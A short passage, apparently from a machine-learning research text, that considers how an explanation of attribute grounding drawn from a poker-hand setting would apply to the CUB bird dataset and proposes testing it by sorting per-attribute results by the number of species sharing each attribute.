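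Furby and colleagues trained no models on birds, and CUB's 200 species codes over 112 attributes are far more varied than their six poker hands. An attribute that 60 species share appears with many different combinations of other attributes. If their explanation is right, such common attributes should be the best grounded on CUB, and attributes near the ten-species cutoff should be the worst. Researchers could test this directly by using the part keypoints and sorting the results for each attribute by the number of species that have it.
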